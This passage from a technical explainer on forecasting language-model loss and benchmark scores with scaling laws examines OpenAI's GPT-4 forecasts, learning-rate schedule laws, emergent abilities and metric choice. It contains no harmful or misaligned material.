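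The same faults affected the predicted loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted loss as a power law in compute, with no irreducible loss, and got an exponent of −0.057. For Chinchilla's law, Pearce and Song give an exponent of −0.155 to −0.178 for the part of the loss above the irreducible loss. When they simulated Chinchilla's law at small scale, left out the embeddings and fitted a power law with no irreducible loss, they got −0.066 to −0.069, close to Kaplan's −0.057. Counting only non-embedding compute had partly hidden the bend in the loss curve that an irreducible loss term would have described.

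Porian and colleagues noticed that two of the older errors nearly cancel. The long warmup and large batch raised the measured losses, while leaving out the last layer lowered the estimated compute. As a result, their uncorrected and fully corrected curves of loss against compute almost overlap. A ladder can therefore predict roughly the right loss for a compute budget but the wrong way to divide that compute between model size and training data.

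### Training past the compute-optimal point

A recipe also includes the number of tokens per parameter, which in production models is often far above the compute-optimal ratio. For example, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens has a ratio of about 640. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the law, its loss is about 0.07 higher than that of a compute-optimal model with the same compute, so a forecast that ignored the difference would be about 3% too low.

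Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested whether small runs can predict the loss of models like this one. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. For each size they varied *M*, the number of tokens per parameter. If *α* and *β* are equal in the Chinchilla form, it can be rewritten as

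*L*(*C*, *M*) = *E* + (*aM*^*η* + *bM*^(−*η*)) × *C*^(−*η*)

where *η* is half of *α*. At a fixed *M*, everything in the brackets is a single number, and the loss above *E* is a plain power law in compute. Changing *M* changes that number but leaves the exponent alone. On logarithmic axes, runs with different ratios should therefore form parallel lines, which is roughly what Gadre and colleagues saw between 20 and 640 tokens per parameter.

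The fit used just five runs to estimate its four constants. Four had 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth, an 11-million-parameter model, had 320. The fit predicted the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model to within 0.7% and did equally well for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens, which is close to compute-optimal. Each of these models took roughly 300 times as much compute as the five small runs together. The extrapolation ratios, which compare each target with the largest single run in the fit, are about 370 and 280.

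Under Besiroglu and colleagues' law, a 0.7% error for the larger model is equivalent to misjudging its compute by about a quarter. That is impressive for a ladder that used so little compute. However, the five runs came out of a search in which Gadre and colleagues trained 435 small models to find good settings. They removed a group of runs that did better than the general trend, possibly because those models had trained for more steps than their neighbors, and then chose four sizes that followed the trend closely. A ladder without this preparation might have predicted less accurately.

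The method also had limits within their own collection. At 5 tokens per parameter, losses did not follow the trend. Forecasts for computer code were often poor when the models had trained on C4, a dataset filtered to keep English text, although those for German text were reliable.

Later evidence suggests that the Chinchilla formula is less accurate when model size and data are badly out of balance. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) compared it with the formula that raises the size and data terms to a joint power, which Ajroldi and colleagues also preferred. They used two large sets of runs and, in their own set, chose each model's learning rate and batch size by a published rule to keep poor tuning from distorting the results. The Chinchilla formula was accurate in the middle of the range but off by several percent where a model had far too much or too little text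 for its size.

On three held-out runs of about 10^22 FLOPs from Videau and colleagues' own set, the typical error was 5.2% for the Chinchilla form and 0.7% for the joint form. On the largest held-out runs in the other set, the joint form was barely better, at 2.3% against 2.5%. The difference was much bigger when they fitted only the runs that used the least compute, which were small models trained for various lengths and models of various sizes trained briefly. The errors on the largest runs in the two sets were then 15% and 10% for the Chinchilla form, and 1.2% and 1.5% for the joint form. A developer who keeps tokens per parameter the same in the small runs and the large one avoids much of this problem, but learns less about other ways to allocate the compute.

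### Predicting the whole loss curve

In Porian and colleagues' runs, learning-rate decay hardly changed the best model size, but it lowered the loss substantially, and the benefit persisted at larger scales. A ladder of small runs trained without decay would therefore give too high a loss forecast for a large run trained with it.

The usual remedy is to give every small run its own complete learning-rate schedule, but then each training length needs a separate run. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) describes a method that uses less compute. It keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it in a shorter cooldown at the end, with results that match those of a cosine schedule. A developer can then start cooldowns from several points in one long run and measure the final loss for each length.

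Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, put the schedule into the formula. Their law gives the loss at any step *s* of a run:

*L*(*s*) = *L*₀ + *A* × *S*₁^(−*α*) − *C* × *S*₂

Here *C* is a fitted constant, not compute. *S*₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, a rough measure of how far the parameters have moved. *S*₂ measures how much the learning rate has fallen, with recent drops counting for less because the loss takes time to respond. Lowering the rate early increases *S*₂ but slows the growth of *S*₁, so a good schedule balances the two.

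With their fitted constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.737 after 60,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 2 × 10^−4. If the rate instead falls to zero along a cosine curve over those steps, the loss is 2.706. At step 60,000 of a 180,000-step cosine schedule, the loss is 2.723. The model and the amount of text are the same in all three cases, yet the losses differ by several times the seed noise of about 0.003 that Ajroldi and colleagues measured.

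Tissue and colleagues fitted the law to two runs of 20,000 steps and used it to predict the loss curves of 60,000-step runs with schedules that were not in the fit. The average error was about 0.2%. The law also worked for a schedule that repeatedly raised the learning rate after lowering it. The fitted constants apply only while the data, model size, batch size, warmup and peak learning rate stay the same, so the test extrapolated to runs three times as long but not to a larger model.

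Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, refined the decay term so that each drop in the learning rate lowers the loss gradually, along a power law that levels off. They fitted the law to three runs of at most 24,000 steps and tested it on other schedules, some of them 72,000 steps long. For a 400-million-parameter model, the average error in loss was 0.0053, compared with 0.0071 for the earlier kind of law. They also used the law to design a schedule that beat the cosine schedule. The new schedule held the learning rate constant and then lowered it, much like schedules some developers already used.

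Loss curves from models of different sizes can also be compared directly. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) plots each run's progress as a fraction of its total compute and divides its loss by its final loss. For compute-optimal models, the resulting curves nearly coincide. If the learning rate decays to zero on a schedule tied to the fraction of training completed, the curves can agree more closely than the random variation between runs would suggest, in some cases for the last half of training. This is possible because a run whose loss is slightly high by chance tends to stay high until the end, so dividing by its final loss removes much of the deviation.

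The collapse does not forecast the final loss by itself, since scaling the curve requires the final loss. It may be more useful for checking a ladder before fitting a scaling law to it. If one model's curve has a different shape from the others, its learning rate, batch size or schedule may not have followed the same rule.

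## What did OpenAI predict about GPT-4, and how accurate was it?

OpenAI's two forecasts for GPT-4 are the best-known forecasts of a large training run. Its March 2023 technical report describes one forecast of the model's loss on computer code and another of how often the model would solve problems from a programming benchmark. GPT-4 lands very close to the predicted curve on both published graphs. But OpenAI gave no figure for either error, and it plotted the coding result for only 23 of the benchmark's 164 problems.

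| | Loss forecast | Coding forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Test material | OpenAI's internal code | HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems |
| Quantity forecast | Loss, in bits per word | Mean log pass rate |
| Formula | *aC*^*b* + *c* | *αC*^(−*k*) |
| Largest small run | At most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute | At most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute |
| When OpenAI fixed the forecast | Shortly after training began | Before training ended |
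| Results shown | One graph | One graph, for one of six groups of problems |

### The loss forecast

OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to the losses of smaller models trained with the same methodology as GPT-4. Each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of at least 10,000. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is right, the largest of these runs took at most 2.1 × 10^21 FLOPs, less than 1% of GPT-3's compute. Few published extrapolations are this long. GPT-3 extended an earlier trend by a factor of about 100, and Gadre and colleagues extrapolated by factors below 400 in their tests.

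The horizontal axis of the loss graph starts at about a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute, so the small runs may span up to six orders of magnitude of compute. A developer would learn much more about how the curve bends from runs spread that widely than from two or three closely spaced ones.

OpenAI made the forecast to check that its training setup worked as intended at every size. It did not publish its rules for changing settings with size. It may have used the method from a 2022 paper on transferring settings from small networks to large ones, but it does not confirm this. OpenAI cites the paper, and Jakub Pachocki, who led optimization for GPT-4, co-wrote it.

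OpenAI made the forecast after training had started, but this is probably not a serious weakness. The company says it used no partial results, and losses from the beginning of the run would have helped little in predicting the final loss.

The choice of test text matters more. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on its internal codebase because it was large, convenient and not in the training data. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have memorized it, but nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. A forecast that is accurate for one kind of text may not be accurate for another, as *Gopher*'s uneven results showed. OpenAI published no loss forecast for GPT-4 on ordinary prose.

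The graph shows loss in bits per word, and GPT-4's loss is a little over 1. Bits use base-2 logarithms, so a loss of exactly 1 bit means the model typically assigns the correct next word a probability of one half. OpenAI did not explain what it counted as a word in computer code, so the figure is hard to compare with anyone else's.

OpenAI writes that the fitted law predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy", but an important error could be too small to see on this graph, whose vertical axis runs from 1 to 6 bits. In the earlier worked example, which had the same extrapolation ratio, the forecast loss was 2.6% too low, and reaching it would have taken 42 times the target's compute. At GPT-4's loss, a 2.6% error is about 0.03 bits, or less than a millimeter on a graph 10 centimeters tall. For GPT-4, the same percentage error could correspond to a larger or smaller multiple of compute,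 depending on the irreducible loss, which OpenAI did not publish.

The forecast is still better evidence than the GPT-3 comparison, because it extrapolated about a hundred times further and OpenAI says it made the prediction in advance. The forecast could easily have failed, as the trend for *Gopher* did over a much shorter extrapolation. OpenAI's result makes it likely that a developer with a consistent training recipe can forecast loss to within a few percent over four orders of magnitude of compute, at least on one kind of text.

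### How the coding forecast worked

Each HumanEval problem describes a short Python function. The model writes the code, and automatic tests check whether it works. If the model writes many programs for the same problem, the share that pass the tests is its pass rate on that problem.

OpenAI forecast an average of the logarithms of these pass rates:

−E_*P*[log(pass rate(*C*))] = *α* × *C*^(−*k*)

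Here *P* is a set of problems, E_*P* is the average over that set, *C* is compute, and *α* and *k* are positive constants. Lower is better because of the minus sign, and zero would mean the model solves every problem on every try. OpenAI averages over problems because a larger model occasionally does worse than a smaller one on an individual problem.

There is some reason to expect this quantity to behave like loss, because both are averages of negative logarithms of probabilities. However, loss uses the probability of one correct token at a time, while a pass rate is the probability that the model writes any working version of a whole program. OpenAI found that the quantity approximately followed a power law in training compute and hypothesized that this relationship holds for all the problems in HumanEval.

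Suppose two small models use 1/100,000 and 1/1,000 of the target model's compute, and their results on this measure are 3.0 and 1.5, in natural logarithms. The result halves with each hundredfold increase in compute. The target uses 1,000 times as much compute as the larger of the two, which is one and a half hundredfold steps, so the forecast is 1.5 × 0.5^1.5, or about 0.53. This corresponds to a geometric mean pass rate of *e*^(−0.53), or 59%. If every problem had that pass rate, the average logarithm would be the same.

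The horizontal axis of the coding graph starts at about a millionth of GPT-4's compute, and the largest of the small runs used at most a thousandth. The small runs therefore span at most about three orders of magnitude of compute, and the forecast extends the curve by at least three more. This is a longer extrapolation relative to the data than for loss, where the small runs may have spanned six orders of magnitude and the forecast added four.

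OpenAI says that it registered its coding predictions before training was complete, and that it used only information from before training. The second claim matters because OpenAI could have registered the predictions late in the run, before it knew the final result but after testing a nearly finished GPT-4 on the same problems. OpenAI did not publish the registered document, its date or where it was registered, so readers have to take both claims on trust.

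### How 164 problems became 23

A low pass rate is difficult to measure. If a small model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, it has a 90% chance of failing 100 tries in a row. Its measured pass rate is then zero, which has no logarithm. Measuring the true rate to within about 10% would take roughly 100,000 tries for each problem and model. OpenAI therefore applied the formula only to sets of problems and models where every model solved every problem at least once, given a large number of tries.

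It then selected the problems as follows:

1. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, which left 149.
2. It divided these into six "buckets" by difficulty, judging difficulty by how well smaller models did. Equal buckets would hold about 25 problems each.
3. It published a graph for the third-easiest bucket only. The graph's title puts the number of problems at 23, or 14% of the benchmark.

OpenAI does not explain why the number is 23. The buckets may have been unequal, or OpenAI may have excluded a few problems because one of the models never solved them.

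Keeping only problems that every model has solved can make the small models look better than they are. In the example above, the small model has about a 10% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 tries. If it does, its measured pass rate is at least 1%, ten times the true rate; otherwise the problem is dropped from the average. This makes the curve too flat and the forecast for the large model too pessimistic. Enough tries would remove most of this bias, but OpenAI did not publish how many it used.

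OpenAI sorted the problems into buckets using only smaller models, so GPT-4's results could not have affected the sorting, though they could have affected which bucket OpenAI chose to plot. OpenAI describes the third-easiest bucket as one where it could accurately estimate pass rates for several smaller models. That is a good reason to leave out the three harder buckets, but not the two easier ones, where smaller models did better by definition.

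OpenAI writes that its predictions for the other five buckets "performed almost as well", with the main exception being the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. It gives no numbers for these five. OpenAI does not claim to have decided in advance which bucket to publish, and unless it did, the graph shows a result chosen after the outcomes were known. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed both the selection and the worst miss.

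The GPT-4 Technical Report did not explain why its prediction for the easiest bucket missed. The cause may be that the formula has no constant term, so it predicts that pass rates will approach 100% as compute grows. Suppose the forecast for a bucket of 25 easy problems is a mean negative log pass rate of 0.02, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 98%. If one problem has an ambiguous description and the model passes it only half the time, that problem alone adds 0.028 to the mean, more than the whole forecast. A few flawed problems could therefore make the prediction for an easy bucket badly wrong while hardly affecting the prediction for a difficult one.

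### Mean log pass rate and the HumanEval score

Even a perfect forecast of the mean log pass rate would not have given GPT-4's score on HumanEval. The score is an ordinary average of pass rates, and the same mean logarithm can go with very different averages:

| Pass rates on two problems | Mean log pass rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | −1.20 | 30% |
| 90% and 10% | −1.20 | 50% |
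| 100% and 9% | −1.20 | 54.5% |

The mean logarithm is the same in each row because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the pass rates, and each pair multiplies to 0.09.

The logarithm gives equal weight to equal proportional gains. Improving from 0.1% to 1% on one problem counts as much as improving from 10% to 100% on another, although the first gain is 0.9 percentage points and the second is 90. This helps with forecasting because small models can improve steadily on the measure while their scores are still close to zero. However, predicting the score itself takes another step.

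The forecast sets a minimum for the average score, because an ordinary average is never lower than the geometric mean. It limits the maximum much less. If 23 problems have a geometric mean pass rate of 59%, as in the invented example, their average score could be anywhere from 59% to 96%. The model would reach 96% if it solved 22 of the problems every time and the last one almost never. Sorting problems by difficulty probably narrows the range, since the pass rates within a bucket should be fairly similar. To forecast the overall score, OpenAI would still have had to predict how pass rates vary within each bucket and estimate the pass rates for the 15 hardest problems, which make up 9% of the benchmark.

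OpenAI lists a HumanEval score of 67.0% for GPT-4, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5, but gives no forecast of GPT-4's score. In its summary, OpenAI claims only to have predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance. A reader who sees the coding graph without the text could easily conclude that OpenAI had forecast the benchmark score.

OpenAI also found 25% of HumanEval in GPT-4's training data. Removing those problems changed GPT-4's overall score only slightly, to 65.58%. But OpenAI did not report how many of the 23 plotted problems were in the training data, or whether the smaller models were trained on the same solutions. If larger models memorize solutions more readily, the overlap could have changed the slope of the curve as well as GPT-4's result.

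The close match on the coding graph suggests that OpenAI predicted fairly precisely how GPT-4 would do on one group of moderately easy problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The graph's vertical axis runs from 0 to 5, so an error of 1% of its height is 0.05. If the logarithms are natural, that would change a typical pass rate by about 5%, for example from 59% to 62%. The match is good evidence that a soft metric can be forecast over three orders of magnitude of compute, but it is weak evidence about HumanEval as a whole, and weaker still about other abilities. OpenAI says that some capabilities remain hard to predict, such as performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task on which GPT-4 reversed the trend from smaller models.

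### What readers cannot check

OpenAI left out most of what an outsider would need to test either forecast:

- **The errors.** It published neither the predicted values nor the actual ones, only their positions on the graphs.
- **The fitted constants.** OpenAI measured compute relative to GPT-4, so *C* is 1 for the target run, and the two forecasts are simply *a* + *c* and *α*. Publishing the constants would have given readers the predictions as well.
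- **GPT-4's compute.** With only relative compute on the axis, nobody can compare the curve with another developer's.
- **The small runs.** Dots on the graphs mark smaller models, but OpenAI did not give their sizes or state whether it had left any runs out.
- **The registered forecast.** Without it, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI registered predictions for other benchmarks and did not report them.

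OpenAI says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so the company had known the results for about seven months when it published the forecasts. It had plenty of time to choose which forecasts to present, although there is no evidence that it hid a failure.

OpenAI said it was withholding GPT-4's size, hardware, compute, data and training method because of competition and safety. It also said it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Competition is a plausible reason to withhold the compute and the fitted constants, which would have helped rivals judge how efficiently OpenAI trained its models, but a much weaker reason to withhold the percentage errors, which would have revealed very little about how OpenAI trained GPT-4.

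Outside critics at the time mostly objected to OpenAI's secrecy in general. Fortune (2023) quoted Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, who complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contents of GPT-4's training set. That omission also matters for the forecasts, because a scaling law applies to a particular mix of data.

OpenAI has since released some of its loss measurements. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes figures for 13 OpenAI base models, measured on held-out internal code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, which supports OpenAI's earlier explanation for keeping such numbers private.

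Later work on other models gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI's coding forecast method would work as well elsewhere. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested several ways of forecasting pass rates. The fitted constants in forecasts based on compute were stable only over the last 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude, while OpenAI extrapolated over at least three. They were stable over about five orders of magnitude when the forecast used the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution instead. OpenAI may have succeeded over a wider range because its training recipe was unusually consistent, or because it plotted a bucket that suited the formula. Results for the other five buckets would help show which explanation is right.

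## Why are benchmark scores harder to forecast than loss?

Loss falls slightly whenever a model gives the right token slightly more probability, but a benchmark score rises only when an answer goes from wrong to right. Accuracy and the share of programs that pass their tests, the figures people quote, are hard metrics. A soft metric is a continuous measure on the same questions, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 predicted a soft metric, the mean log pass rate, and not the HumanEval score itself. Predicting a score from a soft metric is difficult for several reasons, some of which also affect soft metrics.

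### Answers with many tokens

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*^10.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
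| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Suppose a benchmark counts an answer as correct only if all ten of its tokens are correct, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each token right. Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% brings the score from about 0.1% to only about 11%, but raising it from 80% to 95% adds another 49 points, bringing the score to about 60%.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) connects scaling laws for loss to benchmark scores. A model's probability of producing each correct token is roughly *e*^(−loss), where the loss is measured on the answer's own tokens. If every token must be correct, the score on an answer of *L* tokens is roughly *e*^(−*L* × loss), so longer answers magnify errors in a loss forecast. If a developer forecasts a loss of 0.05 and the model ends at 0.10, the score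 on one-token answers is 90% instead of the forecast 95%, while the score on ten-token answers is 37% instead of 61%.

The tokens in a real answer are not independent. If a model's mistakes are concentrated in a few answers, more answers are entirely right than the formula predicts. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge this, but they found that GPT-3 models' arithmetic scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

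### Small models that score at chance

A ladder is useful only if its models differ on the measure being forecast. On hard benchmarks, small models often all score no better than guessing. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects many examples. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25% because each question has four options, versions of GPT-3, *Gopher* and Chinchilla trained with about 10^22 FLOPs or less scored no better than chance, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 scored well above it. A developer whose largest small run used 10^22 FLOPs would have had only scores near 25%, and any simple curve through them would have forecast 25% for the large model too.

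Flat results can also lead researchers to the wrong explanation. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, when its prompt contained one worked example. Brown and colleagues suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

The floor is partly a measurement problem, because a model that occasionally succeeds can still score zero on a short test, as with the pass rates in OpenAI's coding forecast. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested solved some. Multiple-choice tests need many more questions to detect small gains because lucky guesses hide them. Distinguishing a true score of 25.5% from a guessing rate of 25% by two standard errors takes about 30,000 questions.

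### Wrong options on multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice answers can be a single token, so length is not the problem. The difficulty is that the score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from loss to accuracy and measured how much of the relationship with compute survived each step:

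1. The model assigns the correct answer a log-probability, out of everything it could write next.
2. Exponentiating this gives an ordinary probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct answer's share.
4. The model's choice is the option with the largest share, and it scores 1 if that is the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

In this invented example, a larger model is better at the first two steps and worse at the last two:

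| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 2% | 4% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 1% | 5% |
| Probability of each other wrong option | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 50% | 40% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model assigns more probability to both leading options, but the increase is greater for the wrong one. With four options, the correct answer always ranks first if it has more than half of their total probability, and never does if it has less than a quarter. Between those thresholds, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. A correct answer with 40% ranks first if the three wrong options have 20% each, but not if one of them has all 60%.

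Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of openly published models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how well the score correlated with compute across the models and saved checkpoints in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities left the rank correlations unchanged because it keeps the models in the same order. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of the listed options, only 40% of the questions were above 0.75. Using accuracy as the score lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

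Part of that last drop comes from the statistic itself. If only the largest tenth of the models answer a question correctly, the rank correlation between compute and a score of 0 or 1 is just 0.52, even though the pattern is perfectly regular. This doesn't explain the drop from 90% to 40%, because the correct answer's share is continuous. That drop is therefore stronger evidence that the wrong options make scores harder to forecast.

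The study measured correlations on individual questions, not forecasts of whole benchmark scores. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that fluctuations on single questions need not cancel in an average. Moving probability from one wrong option to another affects the score only if one of them was close to beating the right answer, so there is no reason for gains and losses to balance. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Averaging across benchmarks seems to help more than averaging across questions. Gadre and colleagues could predict average error over a set of tasks, though their predictions for individual tasks were much noisier and needed more compute than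 loss forecasts.

### Noise from questions, prompts and seeds

Many benchmarks are small, which makes their scores noisy. If a model has an even chance of solving each of HumanEval's 164 problems, its score will vary between attempts with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 problems, the standard deviation would be half a point. Loss has much less of this noise because it can be averaged over millions of tokens.

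*Signal and Noise* compares forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 tasks. Forecast errors tended to be larger on tasks where the model's score fluctuated more over its last few checkpoints. This fluctuation may set a lower limit on the error, since a forecaster cannot know which checkpoint will be the final one. Choosing a less noisy subset of the questions reduces the problem, but the forecast then applies to that subset and not to the published benchmark.

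The prompt also affects scores, as GPT-3's 14-point spread on LAMBADA showed, and a small model may fail because it does not answer in the required form. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and, 80 times, replaced part of its last layers with random numbers and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 10% of the training text was MMLU questions, the models split into two groups. One scored close to 0%, worse than guessing, because its answers were not valid choices. The other scored 25% or more. All 80 versions of a model three times larger scored around 25% or above. A ladder that includes models from both groups would show a jump caused more by answer format than by knowledge.

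Luck can affect deeper abilities in the same way. Zhao and colleagues also trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Among networks with the same size and training data, some succeeded and others failed almost completely, depending on the random seed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size, but a researcher who trained only one network at each size could see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump.

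*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar behavior in ordinary pretraining, using ten seeds for each of five Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable points in training, when the model learned which parts of the preceding text to attend to. These models are all small, and the larger ones were generally more likely to succeed, so the problem may be milder for a large target run. If it persists, a forecaster can give only a probability that the model will have the ability.

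### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, which means that extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not predict it. They list dozens of cases, such as three-digit arithmetic, which GPT-3 models could hardly do until they reached 13 billion parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. They rescored the same GPT-3 arithmetic answers by the number of tokens that would have to change to make each one right, and the sudden gains became gradual. Of the jumps that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those metrics.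 Their demonstration on image networks is more convincing. They made gradual improvement look sudden by giving credit only when the network classified every image in a group correctly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it does not rule out real ones. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden gains, the loss on the correct answers improved with scale even among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise.

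One reply is that people often care about the hard metric. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program that is almost right may not run. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, object that a smooth substitute does not explain the sudden rise in the score they want to predict. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, make a similar point about policy, where the relevant ability may be one a model either has or lacks.

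Another reply is that some jumps in scores remain when the metric is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of math word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss.

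Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on the exam questions with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer still began to rise only near the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to the options, improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than the 0.75 a model can get by giving every option the same probability. Snell and colleagues also found that jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA remained under a probability-based metric.

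These findings conflict less than they seem to. A metric can be continuous and still depend on the wrong options, as the Brier score does. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used the Brier score to remove jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA models, but the 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues found that it did little to restore the relationship with compute. The log-probability of the correct answer, measured against everything the model could write, is more likely to improve steadily in small models. But the less a continuous metric resembles the benchmark score, the harder it is to convert into that score.

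A loss threshold would let a developer use a scaling law to estimate how much compute a model needs before its scores start to rise. This works only if an earlier model has already crossed the threshold, because otherwise the developer doesn't know where it is. The value of 2.2 also applies only to the text and tokens that Du and colleagues used.

### Forecasting a soft metric first

The most common remedy is a two-step forecast. The developer fits a scaling law to a soft metric and extrapolates it to the target run's compute, then uses a second curve to convert the result into accuracy. The first step can use models that score at chance, but the second needs some models that score above chance, because the relationship between the two metrics can't be measured until accuracy starts to change. Each curve adds error. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) concludes that,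 more often than not, benchmark performance doesn't follow a predictable scaling law.

Newer soft metrics are designed to capture more of what a task requires. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model a solution written by an expert or a stronger model and record its predictions at each token. A model that cannot yet solve the problem may still predict the important steps well. The researchers combine ten measures, such as how highly the model ranks the expert's next token, with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 metrics. When they extrapolated accuracy from early in training to points with 18 times as much compute, their method had about half the error of the alternatives.

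With 80 metrics to choose from, one is likely to fit well by chance. Patel and colleagues measured this effect when they ranked 18 finished models on six reasoning benchmarks. The best single metric, chosen using all the results, had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the true scores. When they chose the metric using only some of the benchmarks and models, the correlation on the remaining benchmarks was 0.54. A trained combination of the metrics reached 0.81 in the same kind of test, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

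### Sampling until success

Hu and colleagues keep the hard metric but measure it more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt the same problem repeatedly until it has succeeded a set number of times, usually once or twice, or has made about 100,000 attempts. The estimated pass rate is successes divided by attempts. A model that would score zero on an ordinary test may have a pass rate of one in 10,000, which is enough to fit a curve.

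Researchers trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters on two mixes of code and text, and forecast the largest model's performance from the others. They assumed that the pass rate follows exp(−*cN*^(−*α*)), where *N* is the number of parameters, a formula similar to OpenAI's. They first fitted one curve to the average pass rate on each benchmark. Then they fitted a separate curve to each problem, using loss on the reference answer to help with problems that the small models almost never solved.

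| Benchmark and training mix | Actual pass rate | Error, one curve | Error, curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | +21% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | −8.7% | +19% |

The errors are percentages of the actual pass rate. Hu and colleagues highlight the 0.05% error in their summary, but it is the best of four results, and on Emoji Movie, fitting a curve for each problem gave a worse forecast than the simpler method. They also extrapolated over a small range. They trained each model on up to about 20 tokens per parameter, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the 1.5-billion-parameter one. For its coding forecast, OpenAI extrapolated over at least a 1,000-fold increase in compute.

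Stopping after one or two successes also biases the estimates upward. Suppose the true pass rate is 1% and sampling stops at the first success. Most runs will take many attempts, but a success on the first or second attempt gives an estimate of 100% or 50%. Averaged over many runs, the estimate is about 4.7%, or 1.9% if sampling stops at the second success instead. The same bias affects the small models and the target, so the forecast can match the measurement even if both are too high. Waiting for more successes would reduce the bias but take longer.

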